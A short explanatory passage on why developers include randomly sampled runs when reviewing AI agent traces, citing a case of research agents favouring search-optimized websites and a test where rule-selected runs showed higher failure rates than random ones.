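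Some runs should also be picked for review at random. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, recommend including a few in every batch, because targeted searches mostly find kinds of failure people already know about. Human testers at Anthropic, for instance, noticed that its early research agents preferred websites designed to rank highly in search results over more authoritative sources such as academic papers.

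Developers also need random runs to estimate how often an agent fails. In the test by Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 52% of the runs selected by rules had failed, compared with 37% of the random ones. A developer who counted failures only in the selected runs would have thought the agent much less reliable than it was.
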